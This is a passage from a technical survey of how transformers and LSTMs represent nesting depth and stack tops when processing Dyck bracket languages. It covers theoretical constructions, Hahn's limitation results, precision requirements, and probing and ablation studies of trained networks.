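| 3: `]` | 180.00 | 0 | 0.75 | 180.75 |

The first bracket has the highest score, which is correct because it is the only one still open after `([]`. Without the opening term, position 3 would attend to itself, since a closing bracket has the same depth as the innermost open bracket. The position term matters at position 4, because two brackets have now opened at depth 2. The square one at position 2 scores 182.5 and the round one at position 4 scores 183, so attention correctly selects the later one, since the earlier one has closed.

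The head copies the vector of the token it selects, which gives the second feed-forward network enough information to determine what may come next. The network allows the closing bracket of the copied type, and it allows opening brackets unless the angle is the one for depth m. The start token covers the case in which no bracket is open. Yao and colleagues code it as an opening bracket, which raises every depth by one and so doesn't affect the comparisons (the tables omit the start token). When all brackets have closed, the head finds the start token as the latest "opening bracket" of equal depth, which means that the string may end.

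With a third layer, the network can also accept or reject complete strings. Each closing bracket attends to the most recent opening bracket one level deeper than itself, which should be its partner, and the network checks whether their types match. The last layer collects the errors, including any depth below zero or above m. The *Cookbook* cites a proof that a single-layer transformer can recognize Dyck languages only if its size grows in proportion to the length of the string.

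### How sharp the attention must be

The second layer works only if nearly all the attention weight falls on one token, even though Yao and colleagues call this a soft-attention network. With the scores above, an ordinary softmax gives the correct bracket 82% of the weight at position 3 but only 62% at position 4, where the other 38% goes to the square bracket that has already closed. The problem gets worse in longer strings, because two opening brackets at the same depth can be just two positions apart, so their scores can differ by as little as 2/n.

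The remedy is to multiply all the scores by a large number, which widens the gaps. The *Cookbook* shows that if the best score leads by at least γ, multiplying every score by ln(8n)/γ keeps the error in a copied bit below 1/4, so a feed-forward network can round it correctly. For a string of 1,000 brackets and a gap of 2/1,000, the factor is about 4,500. The second layer's weights therefore depend on the longest string the network has to handle. The first layer doesn't have this problem because uniform attention is exact at any length.

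### Removing pairs from the inside out

Yao and colleagues' other construction has m + 1 layers and does not store the depth as a number. It uses hard attention, an idealisation in which each head puts all its weight on the highest-scoring token. Each token carries two flags, "matched" and "error", both initially 0. In each of the first m layers, one head finds the nearest unmatched token on the left and another does the same on the right. The left-hand head scores the token at position j of n as j/n minus its matched flag, so every unmatched token scores above every matched one, and the latest unmatched token scores highest.

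The feed-forward network then compares each opening bracket with the neighbour on its right and each closing bracket with the neighbour on its left. If the two brackets face each other, both become matched when their types are the same, and both get an error when their types differ. If they don't face each other, nothing changes. In the final layer, the last token attends to any token that has an error or remains unmatched, and the transformer accepts the string if there is no such token.

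In `([])()`, the first layer matches the square brackets and the last two round brackets. The second layer skips these and matches the round brackets around the square ones. In `([)]`, the first layer finds an opening square bracket followed by a closing round one and records an error.

The layer in which a pair disappears depends on how many levels are nested inside it, not how many surround it, so the layer alone doesn't determine the pair's depth. Both opening round brackets in `([])()` are at depth 1, but the first is matched in the second layer and the other in the first layer. A probe for depth might still do somewhat better than chance on such a network, because when depth is bounded, a pair with many levels inside it can't be very deep.

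A transformer can therefore recognize Dyck-(k,m) without representing depth at all. For predicting the next symbol, Yao and colleagues adapt the construction by adding a special token to the end of the prefix. This token records the depth and the type of the nearest unmatched opening bracket. The task requires only that type and whether the depth is 0, m or in between, so a network could do it without storing the exact depth.

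The adapted version also isn't a typical language model, because its tokens attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones. This isn't essential. Yang, Chiang and Angluin (2023), in *Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages*, prove that hard-attention heads that attend only to earlier tokens can do anything that heads that attend in both directions can do, although the network may need a different design. The star-free languages, which include every Dyck-(k,m), are the finite-state languages that don't involve counting in cycles, such as checking whether a number is even.

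### What Hahn proved about unbounded nesting

Before these constructions, the best-known theoretical result on transformers and brackets concerned their limitations. In *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, Hahn (2019) proved one theorem about the limits of hard attention and another about those of soft attention. The two constructions avoid these limits in different ways.

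Hahn proves that for any transformer with hard attention and any share of the input, say 10%, one can fix at most that share of the symbols so that the output depends on no more than c of the others, where c doesn't grow with the length of the string. The proof goes through the network layer by layer. For each head, Hahn finds symbols that would get the highest scores and fixes them in the string, so that the head attends to them whatever the rest of the string contains. Each vector in the first layer then depends on only a few symbols. Hahn merges that layer into the input and repeats the argument on the next one until no layers are left.

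To apply this to Dyck-1, Hahn makes the first 20% of the string opening brackets and the last 20% closing brackets, then fixes up to 10% more so that the output depends on only c of the remaining brackets. At least half of the string is still free. The opening brackets at the start keep the fixed symbols in the middle from pushing the depth below zero, so the free brackets can still be filled in to make the string correct. Changing one free bracket outside those c then makes the string incorrect without changing the output. Since hard attention fails on one bracket type, it also fails on two.

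The argument requires strings whose depth grows with their length n, reaching at least 20% of n. A language with a depth bound of m excludes such strings. A run of m + 1 opening brackets anywhere makes a string incorrect, so a few fixed symbols can determine the answer. The theorem then no longer leads to a contradiction, so it does not rule out the layer-by-layer construction.

Hahn points out that hard attention has no difficulty with aⁿbⁿ for the same reason. A head can search for a *b* in the first half of the string or an *a* in the second half, and reject the string if it finds either. An LSTM can handle both aⁿbⁿ and Dyck-1 with one counter, but hard attention can handle only the first.

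However, real transformers can take averages, which hard attention can't do. *Unique Hard Attention* (2025) notes that transformers with unlimited precision can recognize Dyck-1 if attention divides its weight equally among all the tokens that tie for the highest score. Uniform attention is the case in which every token ties. Experiments also suggest that hard attention is too restrictive as a model. In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, small transformers learned to decide which of two symbols was more frequent and generalized to longer strings, although theories based on hard attention predict that they can't. Theories that allow only uniform averages also made wrong predictions, because they don't let attention look up a token by its content. Yao and colleagues' two-layer network uses averaging in its first layer and lookup in its second, so neither kind of theory describes it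 fully.

Hahn's theorem about soft attention covers networks that are closer to real ones. If the attention scores can't exceed some fixed size, each token in a string of length n receives at most a constant divided by n of the attention weight. Changing one symbol, other than the last, then changes the final vector by at most a constant divided by n. If the first bracket of a long prefix such as `([][][]…[]` is changed to a square one, the correct closing bracket changes from `)` to `]`, but the network's output hardly changes. As n grows, the best the network can do approaches a guess between the two. Prefixes that end in a closing bracket and still have something open make up a fixed share of the strings from Hahn's grammar, so the network's loss on Dyck-2 stays at least a fixed amount above the best possible. The theorem allows a network to give the correct bracket a very slightly higher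 probability, but it rules out confident predictions.

Bounding the depth doesn't help here, since the depth in this example never exceeds 2. The theorem doesn't apply to the two-layer construction because the construction violates its assumptions in two places. The first is layer normalization. Near the end of a long string, depths 1 and 2 give averages that differ by only 1/n, and normalization enlarges this difference to a fixed angle. Yao and colleagues say this is how they avoid Hahn's result. The second is the attention scores in the second layer, which have to grow with n so that one distant bracket can receive most of the weight. Only the growing scores help with the example, because its two strings have the same depths and differ only in the type of one bracket. Hahn allows for this, noting that for any maximum length there is a transformer that makes no errors, provided that its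 weights or its number of heads or layers can grow with that length.

Normalization can enlarge differences without limit only in its idealised form. Practical implementations add a small constant ε to the variance to avoid dividing by zero. The *Cookbook* notes that Hahn's bound applies again when ε is above zero. One can postpone the problem past a given maximum length by first multiplying the values by a large number.

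The same two-layer design can generate Dyck-k without a depth bound. Yao and colleagues replace m with n in the angle, which gives every possible depth its own direction. The network then needs n as part of its input, and the directions are so crowded that neighbouring depths can differ by only about 1/n² in their dot product. The position term has to shrink to j/n³ to avoid outweighing this difference. Yao and colleagues doubt that training would find this solution.

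### How many bits the numbers need

Both constructions for bounded depth use the position i/n, which needs about log₂ n bits to distinguish n positions. That is 10 bits for a string of 1,000 tokens and 20 bits for a million. Ordinary 32-bit numbers are enough for both, but 16-bit floating-point numbers have only 11 significant bits, so neighbouring positions start to share values in strings longer than about 2,000 tokens. Yao and colleagues stated the requirement as order log n bits and proved that hard attention needs at least that many, even at a depth of 2.

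That lower bound is wrong. Yang and colleagues describe a hard-attention network for Dyck-1 limited to depth 2 that uses only yes-or-no values and no position encoding, and they note that it extends easily to k types and any fixed depth. It matches pairs from the inside out, as before. To find the nearest unmatched token on the left, a head gives the same score to all unmatched tokens before the current one, and the tie-breaking rule selects the rightmost. This rule and the mask provide the order of the tokens, so the network doesn't need position encoding.

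Yang and colleagues report that a lemma in the original proof is false, and that one of the proof's authors has confirmed this. The lemma, which adapts Hahn's method, states that fixing a few brackets can make every token's vector after a layer depend only on that token's own symbol. But a head that scores all earlier tokens equally and picks the rightmost always attends to the token immediately before. Each token's vector then also depends on the token before it, and fixing a few brackets elsewhere can't change that.

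Soft attention needs more precision as strings get longer. It has no rule for breaking ties, so it spreads its weight evenly over tokens with equal scores and can't single out the latest one. In *Characterizing the Expressivity of Fixed-Precision Transformer Language Models*, Li and Cotterell (2025) prove that with a fixed number of bits, soft-attention transformers whose tokens attend only to earlier ones recognize exactly the languages of partially ordered automata, which are finite-state machines that can never return to a state once they have left it. Even strings like `()()()` require a machine to go back and forth between "nothing open" and "one bracket open", so these transformers can't recognize bounded Dyck languages. A soft-attention network therefore needs more than a fixed number of bits to handle bracket strings of every length, but the result doesn't establish that the number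 must grow as fast as log n.

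## What trained transformers compute on bracket strings

The constructions prove that a transformer could compute the depth by averaging and then look up the open bracket, but a trained transformer may work differently. Dyck-1 and Shuffle-k are the best languages to start with, because they require only the first step and because researchers have found counter units in LSTMs trained on them.

### Averages instead of counters

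Bhattamishra, Ahuja and Goyal (2020), in *On the Ability and Limitations of Transformers to Recognize Formal Languages*, gave small transformers the same next-bracket task that Suzgun and colleagues had given LSTMs. The training strings for Shuffle-2 had up to 50 brackets, and every type of network scored 100% on new strings in that length range. The table shows the percentage of longer strings with every prediction right, averaged over the five best settings.

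| Shuffle-2 | 52–100 brackets | 102–150 brackets |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 100 | 100 |
| Transformer, no position encoding | 100 | 93.0 |
| Transformer, absolute position encoding | 85.2 | 63.3 |
| Transformer, relative position encoding | 51.6 | 3.8 |

The transformers without a position encoding came closest to the LSTMs, and they needed only one layer with a single head. The others probably did worse because long strings contain positions that never occurred in training.

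Bhattamishra and colleagues examined the smallest network that generalized well on Shuffle-2. Its attention is nearly uniform, and its value vectors for an opening bracket and the matching closing bracket are similar in size and opposite in sign, as in the construction that computes depth as an average. Different coordinates of the attention output correlate at about 0.99 with the depths of the two bracket types, each divided by the length of the prefix.

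In a one-layer transformer without position encoding, earlier brackets can affect a prediction only through the attention output, so a correlation found there is stronger evidence than usual that the prediction depends on the correlated variable. The one-unit LSTM is good evidence for a counter for the same reason, since earlier brackets can affect its predictions only through that unit. But the two networks store different numbers. The depth is 1 after both `(` and `()()()()(`, and an LSTM counter has the same value both times. The transformer's coordinate is proportional to depth divided by length, which is 1 for the first string and 1/9 for the second.

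An LSTM can also reset its count by closing the forget gate. Bhattamishra and colleagues tested resetting with a version of Dyck-1 that has an extra symbol, `#`, which cancels everything before it. `(#()` leaves no bracket open, while `#(()` leaves one open. Both strings contain the same symbols and end in the same one, so a single attention layer without position encoding gives the same output for both. One-layer networks without position encoding got only 45% of strings right at the lengths seen in training. Two-layer networks got 100% right at those lengths and 99.2% on longer strings.

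A depth bound causes a similar problem. It makes Dyck-1 easier for a finite-state machine but harder for a transformer without position encoding, because the average is the same after `(`, `((` and `(((`, so the network can't detect when the depth has reached the bound. With a bound of 2, these networks got 7.8% of strings right at lengths seen in training. Adding a position encoding raised this to 74.6%, but accuracy on longer strings was only 3.1%. LSTMs scored 100% on both.

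A start symbol removes the difficulty. It occurs exactly once, so its share of the average shrinks as the string grows and gives the network a unit against which to measure the depth. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, found a trained network that does this. Their method rewrites a transformer as a program made of attention averages and functions of single positions, then deletes every part that has almost no effect on the output. They applied it to a one-layer network trained on Dyck-1 with a depth bound of 4. What remained was one uniform average over the start symbol, the opening brackets and the closing brackets, followed by a function that applies three rules:

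- An opening bracket is legal if the opening brackets outnumber the closing ones by less than four times the number of start symbols.
- A closing bracket is legal if there are more opening brackets than closing ones.
- The string may end if the two numbers are equal.

This program made the same predictions as the network at every position in 99% of strings, including strings three times as long as those in training. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because the program reproduces the predictions with the rest of the network removed. It also shows that the network doesn't rely on layer normalization to undo the division by length, since the method replaces normalization with a fixed linear map. With one bracket type, the network doesn't need to undo the division, because each rule compares shares of the same total.

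Other depth bounds gave less tidy results. The network for a bound of 2 gives opening and closing brackets unequal weights and compensates elsewhere. The network for a bound of 12 uses a second head that attends more to the start symbol. The method failed for a bound of 3 because replacing layer normalization changed the network's behaviour. Huang and colleagues chose the network that generalized best for each language, so the tidy program for a bound of 4 may not be typical.

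### Attention to the stack top

Averages of the counts are no longer enough when several bracket types must nest properly. In *How Can Self-Attention Networks Recognize Dyck-n Languages?*, Ebrahimi, Gelda and Zhang (2020) trained two-layer transformers with four heads per layer on Dyck-1 to Dyck-4, without a depth bound. They trained some with a start symbol and some without, and compared them with LSTMs of about the same size. Training strings had up to 50 brackets. The table gives the percentage of longer strings on which each model got every prediction right.

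| | Dyck-2, 76–100 | Dyck-2, 102–126 | Dyck-4, 76–100 | Dyck-4, 102–126 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, no start symbol | 14.5 | under 1 | 42.9 | 9.1 |
| Transformer, start symbol | 93.3 | 58.8 | 93.8 | 72.4 |
| LSTM, no start symbol | 88.3 | 73.2 | 78.9 | 60.2 |
| LSTM, start symbol | 87.0 | 70.9 | 76.7 | 55.9 |

The start symbol helped the transformers a lot and slightly hurt the LSTMs. Going from two bracket types (Dyck-2) to four (Dyck-4) made the LSTMs do worse and the transformers do better.

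In the transformers with a start symbol, each token's second-layer attention falls almost entirely on one token. An opening bracket attends to itself. A closing bracket attends to the bracket left on top of the stack after its partner is popped, or to the start symbol if the stack is empty. In `([])`, for example, `]` attends to `(`, and `)` attends to the start symbol. Yao and colleagues' two-layer construction, published a year later, performs the same lookup.

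Ebrahimi and colleagues conclude that the start symbol marks an empty stack. In Yao and colleagues' construction it has a second use, supplying the 1/i that the network needs to correct the average depth. The second layer's attention maps can reveal only the first use, so it isn't clear which use the other transformers were missing.

To measure how consistently the networks found the stack top, Ebrahimi and colleagues called a string compatible with a stack if a head's highest attention weight fell on the correct bracket at every closing bracket, excluding those after which nothing is open. For networks with a start symbol, all strings of training length were compatible, as were a somewhat smaller share of longer strings. Accuracy and compatibility fell together, with a correlation of at least 0.9 across lengths. This is weak evidence that one causes the other, because almost anything that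 gets worse with length would show the same correlation.

Accuracy also fell with depth, from about 94% at depth 10 to 72% at depth 20 on Dyck-2. We would expect this drop if the model uses a lookup that compares depths, because a wider range of depths has to fit into the same space, but it could also happen because deep strings are rare in training. LSTMs also make more errors at greater depths.

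The transformers without a start symbol are the most puzzling. Their accuracy was close to perfect on Dyck-2 strings of 40 to 50 brackets, yet almost none of these strings were compatible. One misplaced maximum among some twenty closing brackets makes a string incompatible, so these networks may have found the stack top much of the time, but they can't have depended on finding it every time.

### Many solutions to one task

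Wen, Li and colleagues (2023) argue in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* that attending to the top of the stack is only one of many solutions, and that training usually finds a different one. They consider two-layer transformers whose first layer gives each bracket a vector that depends only on its type and depth, and work out what the second layer's attention must do for the network to be correct at every length.

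1. Take a prefix that ends in a closing bracket and still has something open. Insert a matched pair into it many times over. The correct next closing bracket stays the same.
2. Each inserted pair adds the same vector to the weighted sum that attention computes at the last token.
3. If that vector isn't zero, enough copies of it will swamp the rest of the sum. Layer normalization keeps only the sum's direction, so the type of the open bracket no longer affects the result.
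4. The network then can't choose the right closing bracket. To be correct at every length, it must therefore make the two brackets of a pair cancel out.

Apart from a component that layer normalization removes anyway, the condition is

```
exp(s_open) v_open + exp(s_close) v_close = 0
```

where s_open and s_close are the scores that the two brackets receive from the last token, and v_open and v_close are their value vectors. If the closing bracket gets twice the weight of its partner, its value vector must be half as long and point the other way. The value vectors don't change with the query, so the ratio of the two weights must be the same for every closing bracket that attends to the pair. Wen and colleagues call this the balance condition, and they prove that it is also sufficient if the feed-forward network that follows is large enough.

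Even uniform attention meets the condition if the two brackets in each matched pair have equal and opposite value vectors, so attention doesn't have to single out the stack top. For example, suppose the value vector has a separate entry for each combination of bracket type and depth. The brackets in `([](` then contribute as follows.

| Bracket | Entries for depth 1 | Entries for depth 2 |
|---|---|---|
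| `(` | + round | |
| `[` | | + square |
| `]` | | − square |
| `(` | | + round |
| Sum | round | round |

The sum is a complete stack with one slot per depth, much like the one in the cell state of Hewitt and colleagues' LSTM. Uniform attention divides the sum by the length of the prefix, layer normalization undoes the division, and the feed-forward network reads the slot for the current depth. An attention map of this network would be flat and would not show that the network tracks nesting. Wen and colleagues trained transformers with attention fixed to be uniform and got accuracy above 99%.

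A real network only has to handle strings up to some length N, so the condition only has to hold approximately. A pair's leftover contribution must shrink roughly in proportion to 1/N as N grows. Wen and colleagues also prove that single weight matrices can be just as misleading as attention maps, because two transformers that compute different functions can have the same matrix in the same place.

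To test whether training nevertheless favours the lookup, Wen and colleagues trained two-layer transformers with one head on Dyck-(2,4) strings of fewer than 28 symbols. All of them predicted the correct closing bracket at least 97% of the time, but most of their second-layer attention maps did not pick out the stack top. The maps also varied with the random initial weights. Across 40 networks, the average squared difference between two maps of the string `[[[[]]]](((())))` was 2.20 with a position encoding and 2.27 without one, compared with 2.85 for two random maps.

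This string is an easy one, because the brackets open at any moment are all of the same type. A network can close them correctly without looking anything up, so its attention is free to vary. But the maps varied just as much on 40 randomly chosen strings, in tests with two or three bracket types and depth bounds of 4 or 8. In the second layer, the average difference between networks was between 5.1 and 9.3, compared with 3.3 for random maps. (It can exceed the random figure because two sharp maps that select different tokens differ more than two blurred ones.)

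In the first layer, the same networks barely differed, with averages between 0.05 and 0.23, and their attention was close to uniform. So training seems to produce the averaging step reliably, and the networks differ in how they use the result.

Wen and colleagues tested networks on strings of 400 to 500 symbols, about 16 times the training length, and found that those that violated the balance condition less tended to be more accurate. Adding a training penalty for predictions that changed when extra matched pairs were placed before the string reduced the violations and improved accuracy. On incomplete strings, violations no longer correlated with accuracy, although the penalty still helped.

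Ebrahimi and colleagues studied larger networks with no depth bound, which may be why those networks learned a clear lookup. Dyck-(2,4) has only 31 possible stacks, few enough that a small feed-forward network can tell them apart using a blurred average. With more bracket types and greater depth, storing the whole stack in one vector takes more capacity, and looking up one bracket needs relatively less. This explanation is a guess. Wen and colleagues varied the number of bracket types and the depth bound, but they reported how much the attention maps differed between networks, not how often the maps picked out the stack top. Results from a much larger bracket language are consistent with the guess.

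### Reading a variable and then changing it

Attention maps may mislead, so the alternative is to find a variable inside the network, change it and see what happens to the output. In *Emergent Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers*, Tiwari, Gupta and Hahn (2025) took the first step, finding a variable, in one-layer transformers with four heads. They trained classifiers to read the depth of each bracket type from the last layer. To check that the classifiers weren't just memorising their training data, they trained others on randomised depths, and these did far worse.

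Linear probes had an advantage over the randomised version of 48.8 percentage points on Dyck-1 and 85.8 for one of the bracket types in Shuffle-6. Tiwari and colleagues suggest that depth is easier to read with more bracket types because each count changes less often. Each count also stays closer to zero, which leaves fewer depths to distinguish. The networks that Bhattamishra and colleagues examine store the depth divided by the length. If the networks probed here do the same, a probe should easily separate zero from other depths but be less reliable on exact values, especially for Dyck-1, which has the widest range.

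Tiwari and colleagues did not change anything in the network, and they do not claim that it uses the nesting depth. Two later studies did intervene on networks, and their results appear to be opposite.

| | Language | Variable read | Change to the network | Loss in the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiwari and colleagues | Dyck-1, Shuffle-2, 4 and 6 | depth of each type | none | – |
| Singh | Shuffle-6 | depth of each type | remove one depth direction at the end | almost every string has an error |
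| Sharma and colleagues | Dyck-k, 20 to 40 types | depth | remove the depth direction | none |
| Sharma and colleagues | Dyck-k, 20 to 40 types | stack top | block attention to the stack top | 97 points of accuracy on distant pairs |

Singh used the same kind of network and linear probe as Tiwari and colleagues. The probe has a row of weights for each possible depth, and Singh took the single direction that accounts for most of the variation among these rows. Removing this direction from the final activations made the network fail on nearly every string, while removing random directions had no effect. The share of individual positions predicted correctly fell much less.

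This shows that the output depends on the direction, but the direction may not encode a count. In Shuffle-6, the output layer only has to distinguish zero counts from positive ones. Zero is also the easiest depth for a probe to distinguish, so the probe's main direction may mostly indicate whether any bracket of that type is open. Losing that signal for one type would cause at least one error in almost any string that uses the type, which would be enough to explain the collapse. Singh also removed the direction after all the attention steps and recomputed only the output layer, so the experiment can't show how the network computed the depth. Singh names interventions in the middle of the network as the next step.

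Sharma and colleagues studied transformers with two layers and one head. Their main score, accuracy on closing brackets at least 10 positions from their partners, was between 98.2% and 100% on Dyck-(20,10). The first layer's attention is spread out. The second layer puts 98% or more of its weight on the stack top, where uniform attention would put about 1.3%. Blocking this connection lowered accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points for a random connection.

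The nesting depth was harder to find. A linear probe on the final layer predicted it with a correlation of 0.67, but this dropped to 0.18 when the probe was fitted to short strings and tested on long ones. Removing the direction the probe used had no effect on accuracy.

The experiment doesn't rule out that the lookup uses the depth. The probe read the last layer's output, and removing a direction there can't affect the lookup, which has already happened. The score also counts only the type of the closing bracket, which the network can choose without the depth once it has found the stack top. The network would still need the depth to detect that the string may end or that no further bracket may open, but the score doesn't test either. Removing one direction may also leave the depth readable from others.

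Another experiment by Sharma and colleagues suggests that the lookup does depend on this information. They took directions that their probes had identified and removed them from the second layer's queries and keys instead. The attention weight on the stack top fell by 0.78 when they removed 8 directions and by 0.89 when they removed 32. These drops are large, but there are no matching figures for random directions, and 32 directions are half of the network's width. Still, the results are consistent with a network that uses something like depth to direct its attention and then doesn't use it to choose the closing bracket.

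To find where the bracket's type reaches the prediction, Sharma and colleagues replaced an opening bracket with one of the wrong type, which made the network predict the wrong closing bracket. They then copied activations from the original string into the position where the network makes this prediction. This never corrected the error when done before the second layer's attention, and always did when done afterwards. The later copying was bound to work, because no information from other tokens reaches the position after that point. The failure of the earlier copying means that the position holds nothing useful about the open bracket's type until the second layer's attention delivers it. An LSTM, by contrast, has to carry the type forward in its state from the moment the bracket opens.

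The lookup appeared in the second layer of most of the trained networks, including four with more bracket types or greater depth. In one network, however, the first layer's attention specialised instead, and accuracy on distant pairs was about as high. The first layer can't match brackets using a depth computed by an earlier layer, so that network must solve the task in some other way.

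## Memory, precision and state size in the two architectures

When ten brackets are open in a string from Dyck-(8,10), a network needs the types of all ten to close them correctly. Each type takes 3 bits, so a recurrent network must carry at least m log k = 30 bits in its state. (To distinguish the shorter stacks as well, it needs 31 bits, since there are about 1.2 billion possible stacks.) A transformer needs the same information but doesn't have to store it all in one vector. Each open bracket has its own token vector, which contains the bracket's type and stays available until the end of the string. Together, the ten vectors serve as the stack, and attention finds the top one.

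For k bracket types, the two-layer transformer of Yao and colleagues uses order log k numbers per token. With eight types, a token vector has three entries for the type, one for whether the bracket opens or closes, one for the position and two for the direction that encodes depth. The first feed-forward network temporarily uses two more. A larger depth bound changes the directions but adds no entries. In Hewitt and colleagues' LSTM, by contrast, each extra level of depth adds a slot of eight units. Ten levels therefore take 80 units, made up of 30 bits, their 30 complements and 20 constants.

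The table compares the two constructions on a string of 1,400 brackets.

| Dyck-(8,10), n = 1,400 | LSTM | Two-layer transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers in one vector | 80 | 7 |
| Vectors kept in each layer | 1 | 1,400 |
| Numbers kept in each layer | 80 | 9,800 |
| Values a number must distinguish | 0, 1 and −1 | 1,400 positions |
| Steps | 1,400 updates | 980,700 comparisons per attention head |

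The transformer's vectors are much narrower, but it keeps one for every token, and at most ten of the 1,400 vectors belong to brackets that are still open. If it could discard a bracket's vector as soon as the bracket closed, it would need only about 70 numbers for the lookup, close to the LSTM's 80. So the transformer stores the stack no more compactly than the LSTM does, and spreads it over vectors that it keeps anyway.

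The last row concerns time. An LSTM does the same amount of work for every bracket. An attention head compares each token with itself and every earlier token, so doubling the length of the string roughly quadruples the work. But during training, a GPU can make all the comparisons in a layer at once, whereas an LSTM has to finish each update before starting the next.

### Equal precision changes the comparison

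The transformer's position entry needs 11 bits to distinguish 1,400 positions, and standard 16-bit floating-point numbers have just enough significant bits. The bfloat16 format, which is common in training, has only 8, so five or six neighbouring positions in the second half of the string would share each value. The lookup might then select a closed bracket instead of an open one at the same depth.

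Yao and colleagues present their construction as having a memory advantage over recurrent networks, and acknowledge that it needs more precision and running time. The difference in precision matters because the recurrent minimum of order m log k units assumes that each unit has a fixed number of bits. If a recurrent network could also use 11-bit numbers, three would have room for the whole stack, fewer than the seven in a single transformer token vector. At that precision, the lower bound requires a recurrent network to have more than seven units only if m log k exceeds 77, which with eight bracket types means a depth of at least 26.

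A recurrent network would have to store several brackets in each number to get near the bound, and a small error could then corrupt part of the stack. It's quite possible that training rarely finds such a solution. If so, the transformer does have an advantage in width, but the theory alone doesn't establish this for nesting this shallow, so it has to be checked in trained networks.

### Transformers and LSTMs of limited width

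Yao and colleagues trained both kinds of network on Dyck-(8,10), using 2 million tokens of strings up to 700 symbols long, and tested them on strings of 701 to 1,400 symbols. The transformer had two layers and one attention head, because extra heads hurt its performance. The LSTM had one layer. The researchers varied each network's width from 10 to 100 and averaged accuracy over three runs.

As in Hewitt and colleagues' experiments, the score covered only the choice of closing bracket. Unlike theirs, it gave more weight to common distances between brackets than to rare ones, so close pairs usually dominate it. Yao and colleagues report similar findings with either weighting.

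| Accuracy on strings of 701–1,400 symbols | Transformer width | LSTM width |
|---|---|---|
| Above 90% | 20 | 40 |
| Above 95% | 30 | 50 |

The transformer also did better at every width on new strings of lengths seen in training. The LSTM needed fewer than the 80 units in Hewitt and colleagues' construction, while the transformer needed about four times the seven entries in its own construction.

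These widths are per layer. The transformer has two layers, so it uses 60 numbers per token in total against the LSTM's 50, and its advantage disappears. The LSTM's total is 100 if its hidden state is counted separately from its cell state. A second layer didn't help the LSTM, so limiting it to one didn't put it at a disadvantage. But on a string of 1,400 symbols, the transformer has 84,000 numbers in its residual stream. The experiment supports a claim about how wide each vector must be, but provides little evidence about total memory.

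Yao and colleagues then extended the comparison to 16 languages, with 2, 8, 32 or 128 bracket types and depth bounds of 3, 5, 10 or 15. For each language they tried widths of 10, 30 and 50 and reported the best result. In every language, the transformer scored above 99.9% on strings of lengths seen in training and above 94% on longer ones. The LSTM scored below 80% on both groups of strings in Dyck-(32,15), Dyck-(128,10) and Dyck-(128,15).

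The table shows the minimum number of bits, m log k, for each language, with those three in bold.

| Bracket types | m = 3 | m = 5 | m = 10 | m = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| 8 | 9 | 15 | 30 | 45 |
| 32 | 15 | 25 | 50 | **75** |
| 128 | 21 | 35 | **70** | **105** |

The LSTM had a maximum width of 50 units and did badly on exactly the languages that need more than 50 bits. This suggests that the LSTMs ran out of usable space, which would fit with trained LSTMs storing about one bit per unit, roughly as Hewitt and colleagues' construction does. That construction would use 200 to 300 units for these languages. The result isn't proof, because these are also the hardest languages in the table, and a 32-bit unit can hold much more than one bit. The LSTMs may also have had too little training data, since Hewitt and colleagues used up to ten times as much.

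### A position encoding made for the task

The transformer's good results on longer strings depended on how it represented position. Yao and colleagues stored each token's position, divided by 6,000, in a separate entry of the token's vector. They compared this with two standard methods that add a position vector to the token's embedding. One builds the vector from sines and cosines, and the other learns a vector for each position.

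With at least two layers, all three versions were nearly perfect on strings of familiar length. On longer strings, only the version with the single number stayed nearly perfect, even with ten layers. The learned vectors failed because those for positions above 700 were never trained. The single number keeps rising in equal steps, so later positions still have larger numbers beyond the range used in training.

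An LSTM needs no position encoding, because it reads the brackets in order, one at a time. The results on longer strings therefore compare an ordinary LSTM with a transformer whose position encoding suits the task. Yao and colleagues also tested the single-number encoding on English text, training a model to fill in missing words in Wikipedia articles. The encoding that worked best for brackets did worse on this task than learned positions, with a validation loss of 1.55 against 1.31.

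### Comparisons that favour recurrent networks

More recent experiments often rank the architectures the other way round. Butoi, Khalighinejad and colleagues (2025), in *Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages*, trained simple recurrent networks, LSTMs and transformers to accept or reject strings from 18 languages, including Dyck-(2,3). Each network had five layers and about 64,000 parameters. For each language, they trained the networks on 10,000 strings of up to 40 symbols and tested them on strings of up to 500 symbols.

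| Accuracy on Dyck-(2,3) | Transformer | Simple RNN | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of ten runs | 70% | 95% | 91% |
| Best of 40 runs, chosen with some longer strings for validation | 82% | 100% | 98% |

Half of the test strings were invalid, so guessing would give about 50% accuracy. About half of the invalid strings were random sequences of brackets, which are usually easy to reject. The rest were valid strings with a few symbols inserted, deleted or replaced. A network that accepted all of these near misses and got everything else right would score about 75%, so a network that scored 82% could still be accepting most of them. Butoi and colleagues found that the best transformer did worst on strings one or two edits away from a valid one.

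Averaging is a plausible explanation, because it makes one extra bracket harder to detect in a longer string. The extra bracket changes the average by about 1/40 at the longest training length but only 1/500 at the longest test length, whereas it changes an LSTM's counter by a full step at both lengths.

The LSTM in this experiment also had dozens of times the memory it needed, so an advantage in width couldn't help the transformer. Dyck-(2,3) has 15 possible stacks, so 4 bits are enough to record the current one, while an LSTM with five layers and 64,000 parameters has roughly 40 units in each layer. The transformer also used the sine and cosine position encoding, which had already failed in Yao and colleagues' tests on strings only twice the training length. Here the test strings were up to 12 times as long as those in training.

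The two results are compatible because the experiments were set up differently. Yao and colleagues limited memory and gave the transformer a suitable position encoding, while Butoi and colleagues provided ample memory, used a standard encoding and tested much further beyond the training lengths.

### Standard transformers on longer bracket strings

The difficulty arises with more than one encoding. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* reports experiments in which models had to predict every legal next symbol in Dyck-1 and Dyck-2 strings. When training and test strings had the same length and nesting depth was limited to 4, a four-layer transformer solved both languages at every length tested, up to 512 brackets. Without a depth limit, it solved them only up to 128 brackets.

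The researchers trained transformers on strings of up to 64 brackets and tested them on strings of up to 512. They ran each combination of three network sizes and nine position encodings five times. No run solved either language with a depth bound at the full length, and none solved Dyck-2 without a bound. One run solved Dyck-1 without a bound. That network had no position encoding, only a start symbol, which fits the earlier evidence that a transformer can handle Dyck-1 by taking averages.

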